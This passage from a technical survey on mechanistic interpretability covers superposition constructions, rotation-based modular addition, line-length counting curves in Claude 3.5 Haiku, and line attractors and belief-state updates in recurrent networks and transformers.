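So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such features, although they could store exponentially many. Superposition also reduces the number of neurons needed, but not the amount of information needed to describe the circuit. Writing down the two inputs of each of 10,000 gates takes about 266,000 bits, almost the same as the lower bound for the weights.

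This bound doesn't apply to the all-pairs network, which computes 50 million ANDs with 464 neurons, far fewer than the roughly 35,000 given by √(m′ log m′). The bound is for a family of functions, and all-pairs AND is one fixed function. Its weights don't have to record a choice of pairs, since a family with one member requires log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Adler and Shavit's bound for unordered lists is consistent with this explanation. It is proportional to m′ log(P/m′), where P is the number of possible pairs, and the logarithm shrinks as the list approaches all of them (they prove the bound for lists of up to half the pairs).

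Adler and Shavit give another reason why an earlier, one-layer version of the construction beats their bound on neurons: its inputs and outputs are not in superposition. They also say that their bound on the weights holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. Both statements can be true because a network with a separate output for every AND has an output matrix with m′ rows, which can store the choice and order of the pairs without adding neurons. For arbitrary circuits, whose wiring the network must encode, Hänni and colleagues need a width of m^(2/3), which is above the lower bound.

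### Codes for features and for whole circuits

In the all-pairs network, each input has its own random set of neurons, and a gate uses the overlap of two sets. Adler and Shavit mostly assign the sets to outputs instead. To compute f = x AND y, the network sends x and y to every neuron in f's set. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025) explains that each of those neurons computes the AND separately. This works best when each input feeds only a few gates, because the sets then interfere less. Adler and Shavit use it for inputs that feed at most m′^(1/4) gates, which is 10 gates for m′ = 10,000, and have other methods for inputs that feed more.

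The method is called feature channel coding. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found such codes in several small networks trained by gradient descent, and explained those networks completely from their weight matrices alone. This is good evidence that training can produce these codes, though only for networks small enough to decode in full.

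The same idea extends from gates to whole networks. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) described how to compress many small networks into a large one. According to an August 2025 correction, some of the mathematics was wrong. In the original framework, errors grew too fast over several layers. The correction links to a repaired version, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025).

The repaired version copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and reads its value back by averaging the copies. Any two neurons from different circuits have at most one large-network neuron in common. The largest error arises when signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return in the next layer as noise. The repair assumes that small inputs don't activate an inactive circuit, so the ReLUs stop most of this noise before it spreads. If each small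 circuit is d neurons wide, the large network is D wide, and at most z circuits are active, about D²/(z²d²) circuits fit, up to logarithmic factors. For D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, the formula gives 2,500 circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the framework with hand-written weights, on small circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs, and the results were less encouraging. The framework works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the large network. With D = 1,000 and d = 10, that would allow 40 circuits, while 100 would fit without any sharing. By this standard, sharing fits more circuits only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each small one.

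Gibson's *Block structured computation in superposition* (2025) avoids noise entirely by allowing only one circuit to be active at a time. Gibson tested a similar construction with 16,384 circuits, each 8 neurons wide, in a single layer of 1,280 neurons. The circuits together have 1,048,576 weights, exactly as many as a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, which supports the view that capacity depends on the number of weights. Gibson is sceptical of constructions that tolerate noise between layers, because networks can amplify small errors and the asymptotic formulas do not show how large the constants are.

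### Whether training finds these solutions

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer network on the all-pairs AND task with a limited number of neurons. The network learned the task, but its weights were dense, and every neuron helped compute every output. In this respect it is closer to the random layers of Hänni and colleagues than to their construction in which only a few neurons contribute to each AND. Newgas restricted the number of neurons but not the weights, so the experiment didn't test how close training gets to the limits on information.

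*Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises the names of eight athletes with six neurons. Three neurons encode each athlete, and each neuron fires if it receives both a first name and a last name from its own list of four athletes. "Peyton Manning" makes three neurons fire, which is enough for the network to output "famous". "Peyton Ruth" makes only two fire, so the network rejects it.

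When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, a couple of neurons worked this way, but others used a method that needs no superposition. These neurons assigned each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, so that correct pairs summed to zero. Two neurons, ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum), then detect any mismatch. In principle they can memorise any number of pairs, as long as no name appears twice. But this method only determines whether a pair is correct, and a network that also had to recall the athlete's sport would need to represent which athlete it was.

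The longest dispute concerns a model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. A network that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average error of 0.083 per feature, and the trained network reached about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the design. The inputs passed through random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others, and the network lowered its error by compensating for the leak. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the network without the leak, it no longer did better than computing half the functions, even if they had first trained it with the leak.

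The following year, training did find a solution in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) kept the 50 neurons and 100 functions, removed the leak, and replaced the squared error with its fourth power. The fourth power gives large errors more weight, so ignoring half the functions leads to a high loss. The network then computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature had a code of 5 to 7 neurons, so each neuron served about a dozen features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's code, the output generally switched to the second feature. Given the codes, three numbers were enough to rebuild a network with only about 13% more loss: one weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for all other neurons, and one scale for the output.

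Every exponent above 2 that they tried led to this kind of solution, and an exponent of 2 led to the simple one. So whether a network computes in superposition can depend on how training penalises errors, even when the task and the number of neurons stay the same. But all these networks have a single layer of neurons, and in *Circuits in Superposition 2* the worst errors appear only in the second layer, so the experiments don't show whether training also produces error correction.

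### Signs of error correction in language models

Researchers can look for error correction in a language model without knowing its circuits. Networks that compute in superposition have to suppress interference but preserve features, so they should react more strongly to a change along a feature's direction than to one along a mixture of directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction on six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

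One experiment obtained candidate directions by averaging the difference in activations between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It then pushed the residual stream in an early layer along a direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Pushes below a threshold size had almost no effect. Suppose two perpendicular directions each have a threshold of 1. If the model reacts only to the size of a push, an even mixture of the two also has a threshold of 1. If the model applies a separate threshold to each direction, the mixture must reach size 1.41. An exponent p describes where a model falls between these cases, with p = 2 for the first and p = infinity for the second.

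The value of p was about 2.3 for the matched-sentence directions and about 2.0 for random directions. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding features, gave about 2.2. The difference held in all six models and across many variations of the experiment. A value above 2 matters because with p = 2 a model can single out at most as many directions as it has dimensions, and superposition needs more.

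However, the effect is small, since with p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be pushed only about 5% further than a pure direction. This may be because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that were moderately off.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider explanations that don't involve superposition. For example, the model's normal activations might lie on a curved surface, and later layers might pull small disturbances back towards it. A high exponent p doesn't guarantee that a direction is a feature, since a preliminary search for directions with high p found some that didn't behave like features. In a follow-up, Ferreira da Silva reported that the method did not single out the J-lens directions, which an Anthropic paper had proposed as meaningful directions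 for individual tokens. This result lowered the researchers' confidence in both methods. The experiments suggest that language models treat some directions specially, but they don't identify any gates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades evidence on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and these experiments fall well short of the upper end.

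### Approximate gates

If the hypothesis is right, a gate is a pattern of weights spread over a group of neurons, not a single neuron, and most neurons in the group also belong to other gates. In the 1,000-neuron example, silencing one neuron in the group for "A and B" would lower that gate's read-out by about a tenth and slightly disturb the read-outs for thousands of other pairs.

The weights also implement these 50 million ANDs reliably only when few features are active, whereas a Boolean gate works on any input. With three active features, the read-out for a pair that is off averages 0.03. With 20, it averages 1.1, more than enough to count as "on".

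Connections between features also become approximate. A researcher can calculate the weight between two features by multiplying the weight matrix by one feature's direction and taking the dot product of the result with the other's. Because the directions overlap, nearly every pair of features gets a non-zero weight, including pairs with no connection in the imagined sparse network. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses how to recover the intended weights. It suggests learning which of the calculated weights to keep, because training the larger sparse network directly might teach it features or connections that the small network never had.

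Most of the error estimates assume that interference behaves like random noise and largely cancels. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that interference in language models isn't random, and that similar patterns of it recur across models with different architectures and training. This could undermine the estimates, because errors that aren't random may not cancel. In the network with 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, 316 errors of 0.03 add up to about 0.56 if their signs are random, but to about 10 if they all have the same sign. But a network might also arrange its features so that the ones that interfere most are rarely active together, or so that their interference is useful. If the interference is useful, the imagined sparse network leaves out part of what the real one computes.

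The constructions of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit also treat every feature as either on or off. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that features with many or continuous values may be common in real networks, and an AND gate is of little use for adding two numbers.

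## Computing with angles and curved surfaces

A network can add two numbers without AND gates by turning each number into an angle. The best-understood case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Clocks do this with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the procedure from the weights. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the correct answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

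### Adding by rotating

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, 360/113 ≈ 3.19° apart, then 100 sits at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. Their angles add up to 477.9°, or 117.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 37. A full turn corresponds to 113, so adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo 113.

The trained networks use several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step goes k times as far, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the two coordinates of a point on the circle, and it combines the coordinates of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

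cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For k = 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and has coordinates (−0.768, 0.640), while 50 is at 70.1° and has coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The identities give (−0.864, −0.504), the point at 210.3°.

The network then needs a score for every possible answer c. A third identity supplies it:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

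The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so the output weights can hold them, and the score is a weighted sum. The number 37 is also at the angle 210.3°, so its score is 0.864² + 0.504², which is 1 apart from rounding, the highest score any answer can get.

One circle separates the answers badly. With k = 1, the number 38 is only 3.19° from 37 and scores 0.998. With k = 14, it is 44.6° away and scores 0.712, but now 45 is the problem, because eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. Since 113 is prime, every frequency uses the same 113 points in a different order, so the right answer always has two neighbours that score 0.998. The neighbours change with the frequency, however, and adding the scores exposes them:

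| c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The closest competitors are 53 and 21, sixteen places on either side of 37, and they reach only about half the top score. (The table weights the frequencies equally. The trained network gives some more weight than others.)

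Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Removing everything outside a circuit usually makes performance somewhat worse, so this improvement is unusually good evidence that the removed part was noise.

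The account also explains a delay in training. The network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern called grokking. The five frequencies were contributing to its answers long before then. The late jump in accuracy came as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

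Image models can also use this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that takes pictures of numbers and draws their sum.

### Clocks and pizzas

The identities require the network to multiply one activation by another, which a ReLU neuron doesn't do directly. Attention can do it, because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention weights fixed at a constant, which rules out this multiplication. They called the procedure described above the clock, and reported that the networks with constant attention used a different one, which they called the pizza.

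The pizza starts with the same circles but takes the midpoint of the two points. If a and b are at angles α and β, the midpoint is

cos((α−β)/2) × (the point at angle (α+β)/2).

The midpoint's direction from the centre depends only on the sum of the angles, apart from a possible flip to the opposite side. On a clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1 o'clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. The network therefore has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

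The pizza method cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums, but their midpoints are all at the centre. The pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite numbers.

This let Zhong and colleagues tell the two apart. They reduced a network with constant attention to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, which fail at different values of a − b, accuracy rose to 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention got every answer right with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the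 constant-attention network's single-circle outputs, while the clock formula explained 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They examined hundreds of networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. In both kinds, the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency formed a flat disc, the shape you get by adding two points on a circle. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. In networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps a separate angle for each number. The disc is a projection of this torus.

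So the contrast between clock and pizza is weaker than it first seemed. But the finding concerns only the shape at one stage. Later weights can combine the same disc in different ways, which could explain the different error patterns that Zhong and colleagues measured.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

A common description may still exist at a higher level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders after dividing by several numbers with no common factors determine the remainder after dividing by their product. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only 10 is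 in both sets.

A prime like 113 has no such groups, but each frequency produces something similar. For k = 14, the numbers that score nearly as high as 37 are 29 and 45, then 21 and 53, and so on in steps of 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set, and the right answer is the number that scores high at every frequency. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113, their formula gives at least an even chance that, with four random frequencies, the right answer beats every other number by more than a tenth of its own score.

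In trained transformers and in MLPs with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies did grow roughly in this way. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks usually kept their accuracy, although deeper transformer layers needed a more complicated formula. With the modulus 66, which is not prime, networks more often used the frequencies that give exact groups. But MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

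The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors, but broadened the idea when the networks also learned frequencies that didn't fit. The broader version covers both clocks and pizzas because it doesn't specify how a network combines a and b within a frequency. It predicts how many frequencies to expect and which answers will be near misses, but not the pizza's failures on opposite numbers.

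*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a reason why circles appear. If a network represents the numbers as points on a continuum and learns that their order and grouping don't affect the sum, the points have to form a closed loop.

### Finding the rotations without looking for them

Nanda and colleagues found the rotations by searching for periodic patterns. The method in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) doesn't assume a particular algorithm. It looks for directions in which a layer's activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. The space these directions span is a core if it passes two causal tests. Keeping only that space must preserve performance, and removing it must reduce performance to roughly chance.

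Schiffman first trained three transformers to predict a simple random process with four states. Each had a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but after a linear transformation their contents matched with a correlation of about 0.99. Comparing networks weight by weight can therefore mislead, because two networks can do the same thing in different coordinates.

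For addition modulo 53, Schiffman fitted a matrix that describes how the core changes when the input goes up by 1. The matrix mixed rotation with shrinking until the networks grokked, when it became a set of pure rotations. Different networks used different frequencies, as in the earlier studies.

A table with a separate direction for every number would also pass this test. Adding 1 to a number 53 times brings it back to the start, so any matrix that performs the step exactly must consist of rotations. The circles differ from a table in needing only a few frequencies, and that advantage faded with further training. Under continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. With all 26 weighted equally, the right answer would score 26 and every wrong answer −½, as if each answer had its own entry in a table.

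Weight decay explains the growth. It penalises the sum of squared weights, so splitting a job across several frequencies reduces the penalty. One frequency with strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two with strength ½ add ½ in total. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that Schiffman had to remove to break the network rose sharply. An ablation that fails to break a network may therefore have removed only one of several redundant copies.

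Schiffman also studied subject-verb agreement in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a model with 32 billion parameters. In each model, the core of the computation was a single direction, and flipping it reversed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Arora and colleagues had needed about 200 neurons to describe the same behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Both descriptions can be right, because many neurons can write to one direction.

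### Numbers on a helix

Language models also seem to use circles for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities describe most of what the models use about a number: its size along a straight line, and its position on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole structure a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle.

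To compute 37 + 45, the circle with period 10 represents 37 as 252° and 45 as 180°. These add up to 432°, which is equivalent to 72° and represents a final digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 133.2° + 162° = 295.2°, the position of 82. Its neighbours 81 and 83 are only 3.6° away, but the circles with shorter periods rule them out. The circle with period 100 gives 82 and 182 the same position, so the straight line helps tell them apart. The circles with periods 2 and 5 together also determine the final digit, by the Chinese remainder theorem.

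To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one number with the helix's approximation of another and measured how much the score of the corresponding answer rose. They compared this with patching in the full activation, and with a generic summary of the activations that had the same number of dimensions. In the model GPT-J, the results were:

| Task | Full activation | Generic summary | Helix |
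|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but does worse than the generic summary on the other three tasks, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order has no effect, which suggests that the original helix doesn't succeed just because its formula is flexible.

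In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers copy the helices for a and b to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that produces the new helix. They suspect the model uses the same identities as in modular addition, but the evidence that it represents numbers as helices is much stronger than the evidence that it adds them by rotation. Other researchers attribute arithmetic in the same models to many separate heuristics.

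### Counting the characters in a line

The most complete study of curved representations in a large language model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, but its input is tokens, which don't directly give the length of a line. In the paper's main example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop.

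Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. Several attention heads build the curve together, each adding a rough estimate based on the number of tokens since the last line break and their typical length. A similar curve records the line width.

The model then has to compare the count with the line width. If it stored each as a single number, attention could only multiply them, and the product doesn't show how close they are. A count of 45 and a width of 50 give 2,250, and a count of 20 and a width of 120 give 2,400, although the first line is nearly full and the second nearly empty. The model stores them on curves instead, and certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the inner product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. On a simple circle, the rotation would subtract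 an offset from the difference between the two angles, and the inner product would be the cosine of the result, much like the score for an answer in modular addition.

One such head gave about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish the whole range. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

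The interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional space that represents the count substantially hurt predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, within those six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used the mechanism to predict errors. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the example drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those that strongly disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters.

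T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models. How well a model predicted line breaks depended on more than its size. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of them correctly, while a much smaller Pythia model predicted 64%. But T-Tech read the counts off the activations without changing the activations, so the study doesn't show whether the models use the counts. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of evidence to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use the word.

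### Is this analogue computation?

These networks add by turning one angle through another, much as a slide rule adds by moving one length along another. Whether this makes them analogue computers depends on how the term is defined.

The philosopher Corey Maley argued in 2011 that a representation is analogue if some quantity in the device grows as the represented quantity grows, even in steps, like a second hand that ticks. A digital representation uses numerals, whose digits have place values. By this standard the line count is analogue, because a higher count lies further along the curve. The circles for addition are a mixture. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare them to decimal digits, but they may be closer to the dials on an old electricity meter, where each dial is analogue but the dials for units and tens together form a numeral.

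In 2013, Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar defined digital and analogue computation by what a system processes. Digital computers manipulate strings of digits according to rules, and analogue computers manipulate continuous variables. They argued that the brain does neither, because trains of nerve impulses have graded rates but consist of separate events. Artificial neural networks are also hard to classify. Their input and output are strings of tokens, and they run on digital chips, but the variables that explain the addition are angles, which are not limited to a fixed set of values.

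Angles also remain distinguishable after rounding to eight bits, because neighbouring points among 113 evenly spaced on a unit circle are about 0.056 apart, while eight-bit numbers spread over −1 to 1 are about 0.008 apart.

The distinction matters more for predicting errors. A small disturbance along the counting curve should give a slightly wrong count, but one on the circle with k = 14 favours 45 or 29 over 37, much as an error in the tens digit makes an answer wrong by ten.

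### Cutting a curve into features

Most interpretability tools identify separate features. For the line count, they identify ten features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

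Describing the computation with features is more complicated than describing it with the curve. Ten features for the count and ten for the width would have 100 connections through each attention head, and a reader couldn't tell from a list of those weights that they all come from one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". The features are also hard to recognise individually. In the open models, T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of such features often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position.

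The cuts aren't arbitrary, since feature dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues also needed the features to find the mechanism. They first tried without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model keeps the count and the width separate. Once they knew which quantities to look for, they could plot the curves by averaging over texts with known counts. This averaging is easy for characters in a line, but much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to measure. For the steps that choose the next word, they relied on features alone.

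## Networks as dynamical systems and as belief updaters

The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows where activations lie, but a computation also moves them. Some researchers describe trained networks as dynamical systems, each with a set of possible states and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. Others describe them as revising a set of probabilities with each new token, which is also a change of state, but one with a definite meaning.

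### Finding where a network settles

In a recurrent network, the state is the vector of activations h that the network carries from one token to the next. The rule is a function F(h, x) that gives the next state from the current state h and the input x. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged. An attractor is a fixed point, or a larger set of states, that nearby states move towards.

In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak described how to find fixed points in trained networks. They measured how fast the network moves from a state h by the squared distance between h and the next state, with the input held constant. They started from states that the network visits on real data and used gradient descent to adjust h, with the weights fixed, so as to reduce this speed. The search also finds slow points, where the state hardly changes during a task.

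They then linearised the network around each point. Close to a fixed point, F is almost linear, so its matrix of derivatives describes what happens to a small displacement. Along each eigenvector, every step multiplies the displacement by the corresponding eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the displacement remains after ten steps. If it is 0.999, more than a third remains after a thousand steps, and if it is above 1, the displacement grows. The eigenvalues therefore show what information the network retains and for how long.

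One of their networks had to store the direction of the latest pulse, up or down, on each of three input lines. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of directions, and a pulse that changed the combination moved the network's state to the matching fixed point.

### A running total of sentiment

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The main example was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained on Yelp reviews. The LSTM's individual activations look hard to interpret, but two or three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, all close to a single curve.

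This is a line attractor. The state returns to the line if pushed off it, but does not drift along it. The slowest-decaying displacement lasts about 1,000 tokens, and the next two last about 100. Since the average review has about 175 words, the network can keep only a few quantities from the beginning of a review to the end.

Words like "amazing" push the state one way along the line, words like "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it. The output depends on the final position, so the network mostly keeps a running total of sentiment. The linear approximation predicts each next state with little error, which supports this description. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in four types of recurrent network and three collections of reviews.

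A running total can't handle "not good", because it ignores word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The trained network still had a line attractor, but "extremely" and "not" also displaced its state, and each displacement decayed over about as many steps as the word's effect lasts in the task.

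According to *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), networks that sort inputs into N categories generally have attractors shaped like an (N−1)-dimensional simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

Transformers fit this framework less well. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, so researchers can treat depth as time and each layer as a step. But every layer has its own weights, so one layer may change a state that the previous layer would have left unchanged. There is therefore no single function F whose fixed points researchers could look for, but they can look for a quantity that improves from layer to layer. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cite a 2018 finding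 that successive layers of deep networks change their representations roughly as gradient descent would. They prove a version of this for simplified transformers.

### Do dynamical explanations compete with computational ones?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested in 1995 that the mind may work more like James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed, than like a computer. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms, which swing higher as it turns faster, and a linkage closes the steam valve as the arms rise. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, whereas a governor run by a program would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Van Gelder held that differential equations explain Watt's governor better than any program does.

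A common reply is that the two kinds of explanation describe one process at different levels. William Bechtel argued, for example, that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, because the governor uses the angle to control the valve.

The reply works well for the recurrent networks described here. Sussillo and Barak's eight fixed points, together with the effects of the pulses, are also an eight-state finite-state machine, and the line attractor is a program that adds each word's sentiment to a variable. The program is a shorter description, but the dynamics explain why the stored value persists and how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance. These networks also change in discrete steps, unlike the governor. Van Gelder's argument would be more convincing for a network whose states had no such simple arrangement, because its equations might not correspond to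 any short program.

### Updating a belief by hand

A running total of the evidence works when the hidden cause never changes. For example, if a review is either positive or negative throughout, and its words are independent once we know which, then applying Bayes' rule amounts to adding up the evidence from each word. If the hidden cause can change, older evidence should count for less.

A hidden Markov model is a simple process of this kind. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. The term does not imply that a network believes anything.

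Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each token, it switches states with probability 0.2. Let p be the probability that the process is in state A, with p initially 0.5.

If the first token is a 1, we multiply the probability of each state by the chance that the state emits a 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Dividing each by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1. The process may then switch states, so the new value of p is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

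A second 1 gives 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.666 for A and 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.026 for B. A's share of the total is 0.962, and allowing for a possible switch gives p = 0.777. The second 1 therefore raised p by less than 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the first.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the general rule as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

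Here η is the row of probabilities, and **1** is a column of ones; multiplying a row by it adds up the row's entries. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. In the example, T⁽¹⁾ has rows (0.72, 0.18) and (0.02, 0.08). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing these entries by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

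Each belief is a point on a line. This plot shows every value that p can have after one, two or three tokens:

```
1 token   ------o-----------------------------------------------o------
2 tokens  --o-----------o-------------------------------o-----------o--
3 tokens  --oo------o------o-------------------------o------o------oo--
          0.2                          0.5                          0.8
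```

From left to right, the points in the bottom row belong to the sequences 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011 and 111. The last token determines which half of the plot the point is in, the token before it determines which part of that half, and so on. With longer sequences the clusters keep splitting in the same way, which produces a fractal. The update also has fixed points, and a long run of 1s brings p towards the one at 0.782. Once p is close, each further 1 removes about nine-tenths of the remaining distance.

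### Belief geometry in trained transformers

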